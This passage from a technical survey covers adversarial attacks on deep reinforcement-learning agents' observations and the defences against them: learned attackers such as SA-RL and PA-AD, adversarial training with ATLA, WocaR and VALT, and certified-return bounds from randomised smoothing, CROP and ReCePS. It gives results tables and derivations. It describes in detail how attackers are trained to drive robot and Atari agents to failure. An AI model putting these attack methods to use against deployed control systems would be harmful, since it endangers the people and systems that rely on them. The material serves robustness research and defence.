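where $A^\pi$ is the advantage, and the first average is over the actions the policy takes under attack. The first term corresponds to RADIAL's loss without PPO's usual clipping, and the second to the SA penalty. Minimising RADIAL's term alone therefore leaves part of the bound uncontrolled, which gives a reason to use both. The second constant is still very large, so this bound too is a guide to training and not a useful certificate.

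On Atari, RADIAL-DQN was more robust than SA-DQN to attacks larger than the 1/255 budget used in training. At 5/255, it scored 23,820 on RoadRunner, compared with 3,350 for SA-DQN, and won every point in Pong, where SA-DQN lost almost every one. RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours in total, compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

The method sometimes lowered performance without an attack. In Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, RADIAL-PPO scored 6.6 on its training levels without an attack, compared with 8.7 for ordinary PPO. Under a 5/255 attack, RADIAL-PPO's score stayed about the same, while ordinary PPO's fell to 3.4. On new levels without an attack, the scores were closer, at 3.9 for RADIAL-PPO and 4.2 for ordinary PPO.

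Oikarinen and colleagues tested the simulated robots only with the MAD attack, although Zhang and colleagues had already found the Robust Sarsa attack far stronger against SA-PPO. At a perturbation budget of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO kept a return of 4,475 on Walker2d and 3,252 on Hopper, compared with 3,264 and 3,165 for SA-PPO. On HalfCheetah, the undefended policy beat both with 5,179. When the budget doubled to 0.15, the undefended policy's return fell to 1,484, while RADIAL-PPO kept 4,009 and SA-PPO 4,173. A 2026 retest with thousands of learned attackers found both methods much less robust on Walker2d.

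## Training a policy against a learned attacker: ATLA, PA-AD and WocaR

SA-PPO's smoothness regulariser limits how much a false observation can change each action, but it doesn't account for the cumulative effect of a series of small changes. An attacker can learn by trial and error which false observations most reduce the agent's total reward over an episode. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained attackers of this kind and then trained policies to withstand them.

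### The attacker's own decision process

As the analysis behind SA-PPO showed, finding the worst attacker of a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. For the attacker, the policy is just part of the environment, so showing $\hat s$ in true state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

A large penalty rules out observations outside the budget, and standard algorithms can then search for the worst attacker.

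Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in a small gridworld, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 each time it enters a trap. They computed the best policy exactly and stored it as a table, so the attacker had no neural network to exploit. The attacker could tell the agent that it was in a cell next to its true one. The strongest attacker against this policy kept the agent away from the target and repeatedly sent it into a trap. They give the agent's total reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted sum, because the discounted return cannot fall below -10 with their discount factor of 0.9.

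A smoothness regulariser could not make this policy robust, because neighbouring cells often need different actions. A policy that took the same action in every pair of neighbouring cells would take the same action everywhere. The policy was fragile because it relied on exact information about the agent's position.

### Why memory helps

Now suppose the attacker stays fixed and the agent learns. The agent sees only an observation $\hat s$, which the attacker draws from a fixed distribution $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$ that depends on the true state $s$. The agent therefore faces a partially observed Markov decision process, in which the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions. In the gridworld, a reported cell could correspond to several true cells, but an agent that remembers where it started and how it has moved can rule some of them out.

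Zhang and colleagues applied SARSOP, an existing solver for partially observed problems, to this problem. It found a policy with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward under the same attack. However, that attacker had trained against the policy without memory, and they did not train a new one against the policy with memory. The result therefore shows only that memory can defeat a known, unchanging attacker.

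Exact solvers cannot handle problems as large as the simulated robots. For those, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM policy.

### The SA-RL attack

The attack on the robots, which later papers call SA-RL, replaces the exact attacker with a neural network that reads the true state and outputs a perturbation. The training program clips the perturbation to the budget, adds it to the state and passes the result to the agent, which acts on it. The program then stores the true state, the perturbation, the reward with its sign reversed, and the next state. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network. Training the attacker requires running the policy but not access to its weights or gradients.

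This attack lowered ordinary PPO's return from 5,687 to -872 on Ant and from 7,117 to -660 on HalfCheetah, making the robots run backwards. Under Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, the returns were 268 and 489, and the robots more or less stopped.

SA-PPO was more robust but still lost more return than earlier tests had suggested. Its return on Ant fell from 4,292 to 2,511, whereas the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it only to 3,412. On Walker2d it fell from 4,487 to 2,908, on Hopper from 3,705 to 1,076, and on HalfCheetah from 3,632 to 3,028.

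Each of these figures is the lowest return from a search over 100 to 200 attackers with different training settings, but the search does not always find the worst attacker. In the original SA-PPO tests, a hand-designed attack lowered the Walker2d return to 2,076 for an agent with the same natural return.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the agent's policy and the attacker in turn, using PPO for both. In each round, it first holds the attacker fixed and updates the policy on a batch of steps in which the agent acts on the attacker's false observations. It then holds the policy fixed and updates the attacker on a new batch of steps against that policy.

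The agent has to learn from the false observations it acted on. Zhang and colleagues found that using the true states instead in its updates gave worse results. The agent and attacker networks both start untrained, so the agent trains against a weak attacker at first. This may be why ATLA avoids the collapse that naive adversarial training caused in the SA-PPO experiments. The agent still needed extra encouragement to explore.

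The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack, including SA-RL. The naive version used the critic-based attack during training.

| Training and network | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, feedforward | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / -660 | 5,687 / -872 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / -886 | 5,696 / -513 |
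| Naive, feedforward | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / -672 |
| SA-PPO, feedforward | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA, feedforward | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA, LSTM with smoothness regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

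Memory helped little without robust training. The ordinary LSTM policy did slightly better under attack than the feedforward one on three robots and worse on HalfCheetah, where its return fell to -886. This is not surprising, because training only on true observations does not teach an agent to check them against its memory. With ATLA, the LSTM was more robust than the feedforward network on all four robots, most clearly on Walker2d.

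In Zhang and colleagues' results, training against the learned attacker without a regulariser or memory (feedforward ATLA) was less effective than SA-PPO on every robot, and it barely worked on Ant. These results contradict their statement that feedforward ATLA outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

Adding the regulariser to the LSTM made the largest difference, raising the lowest return from 716 to 3,765 on Ant and from 2,485 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah agent kept 78% of its natural return, and that natural return was well above SA-PPO's. The comparison does not include an LSTM trained with the regulariser but without the learned attacker, so it does not show how much each contributed.

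These results come from one agent per setting. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting, ranked them using attacks that need less compute, and applied SA-RL only to the median agent. Returns could also vary greatly between episodes. For feedforward ATLA on HalfCheetah, the standard deviation was 2,097 around a mean of 2,170.

The Robust Sarsa attack reduced the full ATLA agent's return on HalfCheetah to 4,806, while the learned SA-RL attacker reduced it only to 5,058. Robust Sarsa was also the stronger attack on Walker2d. A worst-case attacker would be at least as strong as any hand-designed one, so the SA-RL search had not found the strongest attack. The agent may also have become particularly good at resisting the type of attacker it trained against.

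### PA-AD chooses the harmful action first

An SA-RL attacker has to output one number for every number the agent observes, which means 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant and one per pixel for an Atari game. These numbers matter only through the action they cause, and Ant's action has just eight numbers. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this to design a more efficient attack called PA-AD.

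PA-AD splits the attack between two components. The "director" is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It reads the true state and chooses an action $\hat a$ that it wants the agent to take. The "actor" does no reinforcement learning. It uses the gradient of the agent's policy to search for the permitted observation that brings the agent's action closest to $\hat a$:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\tilde s)-\hat a\|$$

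The agent acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. Over many episodes, the director learns which actions do lasting harm, but it doesn't have to learn how to make the agent take them.

For a policy that samples its actions at random, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that, in decision processes with finitely many states, at least one most damaging attack always shifts them this far, so the director doesn't need to consider smaller shifts. The guarantee does not fully hold in practice, because their actor often takes only one gradient step and the director may not learn the best strategy.

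The smaller search helped even in simple tasks. In MountainCar, where the agent observes only two numbers, SA-RL lowered the return to -128. After the same number of training steps, PA-AD lowered it to -199.45, close to the minimum of -200. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the sparse rewards, which give an attacker little to learn from while it explores.

On Atari, PA-AD made an undefended DQN lose every point of Pong with a perturbation budget of 0.0002 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SA-RL, given as much training, hardly affected the score. The budget is about a twentieth of one brightness level, so rounding the pixels to whole levels would erase the perturbation. An attacker would therefore have to change the numbers inside the agent's software rather than the picture on the screen.

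PA-AD was also much stronger against most of the robot policies that had seemed robust. On Ant, it lowered SA-PPO's return to -1,296, compared with 2,511 under SA-RL. The full ATLA agent, which had kept 3,765 of 5,359 in the earlier tests, kept 220. On HalfCheetah, ATLA's lowest return fell from 4,806 to 2,576. However, SA-RL did more harm to the undefended HalfCheetah policy. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs the policy's weights, which a developer testing their own agent has but an outside attacker may not.

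PA-AD did not lower SA-DQN's score in BankHeist, where nearly all of the agent's actions had certificates. In RoadRunner at 3/255, however, it lowered RADIAL-DQN's score from 39,102 to 1,366, while the strongest of the older attacks lowered it to 9,808.

### Training against PA-AD, and the cost of testing

PA-ATLA uses the same alternating training as ATLA, with PA-AD as the attacker. Under PA-AD, it kept a return of 2,986 out of 5,469 on Ant and 3,840 out of 6,289 on HalfCheetah, far more than ATLA did. On Hopper, however, PA-ATLA kept 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL, where ATLA kept 1,772. Each method did better on Hopper against the kind of attacker it had trained with. Sun and colleagues rank the agents by their average return across attacks, but the lowest return is more informative, because a real attacker would choose the attack that works best.

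Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings against the ordinary Walker2d policy, whose natural return is 4,472. Only one SA-RL attacker cut the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a tenth of the PA-AD attackers cut it to below 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester who tried just a few settings could easily mistake an undefended policy for a robust one. Andam and colleagues later found that the best settings against one agent often fail against another, so testers need to search again for each agent.

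These searches take a lot of computing time. Training one attacker on Ant took 4.88 hours for SA-RL and 3.76 hours for PA-AD. Sun and colleagues report the strongest of 50 PA-AD attackers, which at that rate takes about 188 hours of computing per agent, compared with roughly 12 hours to train the agent itself.

### WocaR learns a worst-case value

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, removed the attacker from training. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates how badly an attack could go from the agent's ordinary experience. It trains an extra critic $\underline Q$ to satisfy

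$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some permitted observation could make the policy take in the next state $s'$. Suppose that an action earns 1 now and γ is 0.9. In the next state the policy would normally choose an action worth 10, but an attacker could make it choose one worth 2. The critic's target is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, compared with 10 if the policy chose normally. Because the minimum applies at every step, low values spread back to the states that lead into danger.

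Liang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a worst-case critic with two routes home, one of which passes a bomb. Without an attack, both routes are equally good. A smoothness regulariser makes the agent's steps steadier on either route but gives it no reason to prefer the safer one. The worst-case critic does, because a small change of action beside the bomb can be disastrous.

WocaR uses the critic in two ways. When PPO updates the policy, WocaR adds a multiple of $\underline Q$ to each action's advantage, so the agent favours actions that are good both normally and under attack. It also gives the smoothness regulariser more weight in states where a bad action would reduce the return more. In Pong, for instance, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters.

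In principle, WocaR finds the actions in $A_{\text{adv}}$ by convex relaxation, which cannot miss any, so the exact solution would be a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The trained critic does not guarantee this bound because it is an approximation, and for the robots WocaR searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may miss it. The paper is also inconsistent about how it bounds the policy's actions, since the algorithm uses interval bounds but the implementation notes mention PGD, which can overlook possible actions. During training on Walker2d and Ant, the critic's estimates followed the same trend as the measured return under attack, though on a different scale.

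Liang and colleagues compared the methods under random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, with 100 attackers of each learned type. The table gives the natural return, then the lowest return under any attack. The last two columns give training times in hours.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Time, Hopper | Time, Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,292 / -1,296 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
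| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| ATLA | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 5,359 / 220 | 5.6 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| WocaR | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

WocaR had the highest worst-case return on all four robots, and its natural returns were about as high as PA-ATLA's. It needed 2 million training steps on Hopper and 7.5 million on Ant, while ATLA and PA-ATLA needed 5 million and 10 million. On Hopper, it also took less time to train than SA-PPO for the same number of steps. This is probably due to differences in implementation, since WocaR has to train an extra network.

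The agents also learned to move differently. The PA-ATLA Walker2d agent hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overfitting to its attacker. The WocaR agent lowered its body, a more natural way to avoid falling.

On Atari, WocaR-DQN improved on earlier methods but was still far from robust to larger perturbations. In RoadRunner, it scored 44,156 without an attack and 8,239 under PA-AD with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Under the same attack, SA-DQN scored 5,516 and RADIAL-DQN scored 1,290. Training WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours, one hour more than RADIAL-DQN and about half as long as SA-DQN.

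### Deriving the attacker from the agent's own values

PPO discards its experience after each update. Off-policy algorithms store experience and reuse it many times, so they need far fewer steps in the environment. Alternating training works poorly with them because the attacker has to learn from the current agent's behaviour, and the agent keeps changing. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using "virtual alternative training" (VALT). They built it on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the agent's actions.

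VALT relies on a symmetry between the two sides. Whatever the agent gains, the attacker loses, so the value to the attacker of showing $\hat s$ in true state $s$ is, leaving out the terms that reward randomness,

$$Q_{\text{att}}(s,\hat s)=-\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

Because the agent already learns $Q$, the attacker needs no value network or steps of its own. Robust Sarsa uses a similar calculation, but it learns its values by observing the agent when it is not under attack. VALT learns $Q$ assuming that the attacks continue in later steps.

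The attacker in VALT draws each observation $\hat s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha)$, where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's expected value in state $s$ if it acts on $\hat s$. The attacker therefore favors harmful observations but does not always choose the worst one. If two observations would leave the agent with values of 10 and 8, an attacker with α = 1 chooses the more harmful one about 7.4 times as often as the other. With α = 10, the ratio is about 1.2. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution, while VALT-EPS approximates a softened attacker by mixing random observations with the worst one found by gradient search.

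Nakanishi and colleagues retrained the earlier methods and tested every agent with eight attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD attackers trained with both PPO and SAC. The table lists the natural return, then the lowest return under attack. Steps are in millions, listed for Hopper and then Ant. For ATLA and PA-ATLA, they include the attacker's steps.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Steps |
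|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with smoothness regulariser | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 5,543 / 3,196 | 5 / 10 |
| ATLA | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,082 / 3,504 | 5,433 / 2,408 | 10 / 20 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,137 / 3,235 | 5,350 / 2,700 | 10 / 20 |
| WocaR | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 4,388 / 1,566 | 5,501 / -637 | 2 / 10 |
| SAC | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 10,985 / -51 | 6,583 / -1,953 | 0.5 / 3 |
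| SAC with smoothness regulariser | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,790 / 68 | 0.5 / 3 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 0.5 / 3 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 5,881 / 3,584 | 6,719 / 2,757 | 0.5 / 3 |

VALT needed between a seventh and a twentieth of ATLA's steps and had the highest worst-case return on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but SAC without any defence did nearly as well on Hopper. On the other two robots, the highest worst-case return came from training with a smoothness regulariser and no attacker, using SAC on Walker2d and PPO on Ant. These results also fill part of the gap in the original ATLA comparison. Adding a learned attacker to PPO helped on Hopper, HalfCheetah and especially Walker2d, but not on Ant.

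When all the training data on Ant came from attacked episodes, VALT-SOFT became too pessimistic and training failed, as it had with naive adversarial training. An even mix of clean and attacked data generally worked well.

On Ant, a simple gradient search did more damage to both versions of VALT than any other attack, including the learned ones. It searched for the observation that minimised the agent's own $Q$, which gives the attacker a ready-made estimate of long-term harm. PPO agents have no $Q$ network, so Nakanishi and colleagues used a weaker critic-based version of the attack on them, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to VALT.

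WocaR's lowest return on Ant was -637, compared with 3,164 in its original tests. Part of the difference comes from how the attacker was trained, since PA-AD lowered the return to 896 when trained with PPO and to -637 when trained with SAC. But even 896 is far below the original figure, so the retrained agent was probably also less robust. The attacker's training algorithm mattered even more for the Walker2d agent trained with PPO and the smoothness regulariser. Its return fell from 4,323 to 4,101 under SA-RL trained with PPO, but to 293 when the attacker was trained with SAC.

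## Certified returns for sequential policies: CROP and policy smoothing

The measured robustness of policies has kept changing as attackers improved, whereas a certificate covers every attacker within a given perturbation budget. In 2021 two groups published certificates for the return over a whole episode. Both use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a model's inputs.

### Randomised smoothing for a classifier

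A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to its input many times and returns the class that the underlying network picks most often. In the notation of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\xi)=c\big), \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where $f$ is the network and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. An attacker who changes $x$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy inputs. If the change is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network receives mostly the same inputs as before.

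Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter made this exact in 2019. They measured the change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all coordinates. If the network picks a class on a share $p$ of the noisy inputs, then after a change of size $B$ it still picks that class on a share of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, to find the network that would lose the most votes. For two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, that network divides the inputs with a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and the formula gives its share of votes after the attack.

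The prediction cannot change while this share stays above one half. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $p = 0.95$, that holds for any change smaller than 0.33, the certified radius. As *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) points out, the method does not need the network's parameters, so it avoids the looseness that builds up in layer-by-layer bounds for recurrent classifiers. However, $p$ must be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

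### An attacker who reacts to earlier noise

Adding noise to every observation and treating the whole episode as one long input does not extend the same proof to policies, as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) explain in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier's attacker chooses the perturbation before the noise is drawn, but a policy's attacker chooses a new one at every step, after seeing the agent's earlier actions, which reveal something about the earlier noise.

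Suppose an episode has two observations. The attacker leaves the first unchanged, then adds 0.1 to the second if the first noise value was positive and subtracts 0.1 if it was negative. This splits the Gaussian cloud of noisy observations into two halves and moves them in opposite directions. The proof that uses a flat boundary does not apply here, because it requires the whole cloud to shift together.

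Kumar and colleagues proved an adaptive version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma to deal with this. Their attacker can use the full history of states, actions, observations and noise, but has one budget for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \|\varepsilon_t\|_2^2}\;\le B$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$. The proof replaces this attacker with simpler ones that are at least as harmful in the worst case. An attacker who makes random choices gains nothing from the randomness, because at least one of the possible choices does as much harm as the average. Any unspent budget can go into the last step. The proof then works backwards, merging each perturbation into the one before it. Gaussian noise looks the same in every direction, so the worst case depends only on how much budget remains and not on how the attacker divides it. In the end the whole budget sits in one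 coordinate of the first observation. This is a fixed shift, so the classifier formula applies again:

$$\Pr(\text{return}\ge R \text{ under attack}) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent reaches a return of $R$ with noise but no attacker.

The bound has to hold for every possible game and policy, and in the worst of these an attack on the first observation does as much harm as any other. It therefore doesn't show that the first step is the best time to attack a real agent. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step example in which the agent earns its reward only if the first coordinate of the noisy observation is below a threshold. An attack on that coordinate lowers the agent's chance of success to exactly the bound, so a tighter bound would need extra assumptions about the game.

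### What an episode-wide budget allows

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the agent reaches its target return in 95% of noisy episodes. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 1.645$, an attack with a total $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 still leaves the agent a guaranteed success rate of at least $\Phi(1.645 - 1)$, or 74%. The attacker can use that budget to perturb one observation by 0.2 or 100 observations by 0.02 each. Perturbing 200 observations by 0.02 each takes a budget of $0.02\sqrt{200} = 0.283$ and lowers the guarantee to 59%. Perturbing all 200 by 0.2 each takes a budget of 2.83 and lowers the guarantee to practically zero.

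If the episode is four times as long and the attack on each step stays the same size, the noise has to double to keep the same guarantee. More noise helps only if the agent can still do its task, so Kumar and colleagues also add noise during training.

### Policy smoothing on Pong, Freeway and Cartpole

Policy smoothing adds almost no computation at run time, because the agent draws noise once per observation and acts on the noisy observation. Certification takes longer. For each task, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 noisy episodes without an attacker. They estimated the probability of reaching each possible return, lowered these probabilities using the formula, and combined them into a lower bound on the mean return with 95% confidence. One-round Pong took under half a second per episode, so its certificate took a little over an hour.

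In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. In Freeway, it guides a chicken across a busy road, and Kumar and colleagues stopped each game after 250 steps. They shortened Pong to a single point, which takes about 100 steps. The attacker could change each frame only when it first appeared, and the altered frame stayed in the agent's short memory of four or five frames. The Atari games also repeated some actions at random. Otherwise, an agent could have memorised a winning sequence and ignored its observations, which would have made it perfectly robust.

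For comparison, Kumar and colleagues attacked undefended agents with a method that uses its budget selectively. It changes an observation only if this can make the agent choose an action whose estimated value is well below the best one, and it stops as soon as the agent's choice changes. On Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the undefended agent's measured return under this attack. The comparison is demanding because the certificate covers every attacker within the budget. Kumar and colleagues do not report the same result for Freeway, and they plot the returns as curves without listing the values.

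Kumar and colleagues' Cartpole tests also suggest that memory can be a weakness. An undefended agent that used five frames was much more vulnerable than one that used a single frame, although one frame contains everything needed for the task. They suggest that having 20 inputs instead of 4 gave the attacker more to exploit.

Kumar and colleagues' best attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allow for, even though they adapted it to the noise by averaging over 128 random draws. They could not tell whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak. The attack targets the agent's average response, but the agent acts on a single noisy observation, so the attack may often fail. Weak attacks have made many randomised image classifiers look robust, so only the certified part of these returns is dependable.

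In a full game of Pong, which runs until one side has 21 points, the certificates became useless. The formula allows for games in which one perturbation ruins every later reward, but losing a point in Pong hardly affects the next one. An attacker needs $\sqrt n$ times the budget to do the same damage in $n$ rounds, while the noise the agent can tolerate stays the same. For example, a budget of $0.5\sigma$ for one round lowers a 95% probability to 87%. Repeating that attack over 25 rounds takes a total budget of $2.5\sigma$, which lowers the same 95% to 20%.

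### CROP's certificates for single actions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use the more common kind of budget, in which the attacker may change every observation by up to ε, here measured by the ℓ2 norm. Their certificates are for DQN agents. At each step, the agent averages its action values over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. The action cannot change under any perturbation smaller than

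$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big]$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averages for the chosen action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, values between 0 and 10, and averages of 8 and 6, the certified radius is 0.059. Increasing $\sigma$ raises the factor in front but also tends to bring the two averages closer together, so there is a best amount of noise for each agent and game.

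In Pong, the radius was small when a new ball set off towards the opponent, grew quickly as the ball came back towards the agent's paddle, and fell sharply once the opponent had missed. The agent's choice was therefore hardest to change as the ball approached its paddle, when that choice mattered most.

Wu and colleagues compared several ways of training the agents. On Freeway, ordinary training and naive adversarial training (attacking half of the frames) gave small radii at every noise level. RADIAL reached a radius of 1.6 with $\sigma = 1.0$, and both versions of SA-DQN exceeded 2.0 with $\sigma = 4.0$, without losing natural return. On Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the largest radii, but most agents tolerated only a $\sigma$ of 0.01 to 0.03.

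These certificates cover adaptive attackers because they hold for every permitted change to the current observation, whatever happened earlier. Wu and colleagues developed two further methods to bound the return.

### From actions to returns

Their global smoothing works much like policy smoothing. The agent acts on one noisy copy of each observation, and the certificate treats the return as a function of all the perturbations in an episode of $H$ steps. A budget of ε per step allows a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. The simpler version takes the mean return without an attacker and subtracts

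$$\frac{J_{\max}-J_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt H$$

where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns. With 200 steps of 0.02, $\sigma = 0.2$ and returns between 0 and 1, it subtracts 1.13, which is more than the whole range. Policy smoothing kept a guarantee of 59% in the same case.

The other version bounds a percentile of the return. The median return under attack is at least the $\Phi(-\varepsilon\sqrt H/\sigma)$ quantile of the returns without an attack, which is the 7.9th percentile in the same example. An agent that fails in 5% of noisy episodes without an attacker would therefore still succeed in at least half of its episodes under attack.

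Wu and colleagues warn that global smoothing does not cover adaptive attackers, because their proof requires the noise for every step to be known in advance. This warning is unnecessary for the percentile version, because its formula is the same as that of Kumar and colleagues with $B = \varepsilon\sqrt H$, and the adaptive lemma covers every attacker within that total.

The remaining method, local smoothing with a search, uses the averaged action values. For each state, it calculates how large a perturbation must be before each other action becomes possible. It then simulates the game for every action the attacker could cause, building a tree of possible trajectories, and takes the lowest return in the tree. To certify a larger budget, it raises ε to the next value at which a new action becomes possible and extends the tree. If rewards are never negative, it can abandon a trajectory once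 its total reward reaches the lowest total found so far.

This bound covers an adaptive attacker who uses the full ε at every step, since the tree contains every trajectory such an attacker could cause. It has no $\sqrt H$ penalty, because averaging makes the agent's choice nearly deterministic and each step has its own certificate. But the bound applies only to a deterministic game with one fixed starting state, and computing it requires returning the game to earlier states.

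Wu and colleagues compared the bounds with the returns under a ten-step PGD attack. For a wide range of budgets, the attack lowered the return exactly to the bound, so the worst-case return is known at those budgets. In other cases, agents with equal returns under attack had very different certificates.

CROP gives a few exact values for 200 steps of Freeway, where each crossing earns one point. With a budget of 0.001, SA-DQN with convex relaxation had a certified return of 3. RADIAL had a certified return of 2 with a budget of 1.2, and 1 with a budget of 1.5. On Pong, the search gave useful certificates only for very small budgets.

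The confidence in these returns is much lower than it appears. Each state's certificate holds with 95% confidence, so by Wu and colleagues' formula, a search through $N$ attackable states has an overall confidence of $0.95^N$, or 0.0035% for 200 states. Their threat model allows an attack on every step, although they argue that $N$ is usually small because attackers can rarely change many steps. Raising the confidence per state to 99.975% would give about 95% overall for 200 states and widen the sampling margin only from 1.2% to 2.0% of the value range. Some of the smaller radii would disappear, so the published returns need recalculating.

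### Certificates by convex optimisation

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, certify the mean return directly instead of certifying the chance of reaching each threshold. An attack changes the probabilities of different episodes, and the noise limits how far it can change them. Their method considers every probability distribution within that limit and finds the lowest mean return. This is a problem with infinitely many variables, but it has an equivalent form with only two, $\nu$ and $\eta$:

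$$\max_{\nu>0,\;\eta}\;\nu\Big[\eta-\mathbb E\,f^*\big(\eta+\varepsilon_D-J/\nu\big)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the return of a noisy episode without an attacker, $\varepsilon_D$ is the limit on the change in distribution, and the function $f^*$ depends on how the method measures that change. Any values of $\nu$ and $\eta$ give a valid lower bound, so the program can choose them using 1,000 episodes and then calculate the final bound from 10,000 new ones.

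Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing on Cartpole and Freeway, especially for larger budgets, though the difference shrank as the noise increased. Their bound cannot be tighter in theory, although they argue that it is. In a one-step game where the reward falls steadily as the first noisy coordinate rises, an attack on that coordinate lowers the chance of reaching every target return by exactly the amount in Kumar and colleagues' formula. Such a game can produce any distribution of returns without an attacker, and Mu and colleagues' method uses only that distribution, so a higher bound would be false for this game. Their gains must come from how the methods handle sampling error and thresholds, unless some of the new bounds are too high.

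The method's clearer advantage is that it extends to other attacks, including those limited by the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm) or by the number of actions the attacker may override.

### Certificates for cautious agents

A mean return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapted Mu and colleagues' method to a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

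$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta J}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

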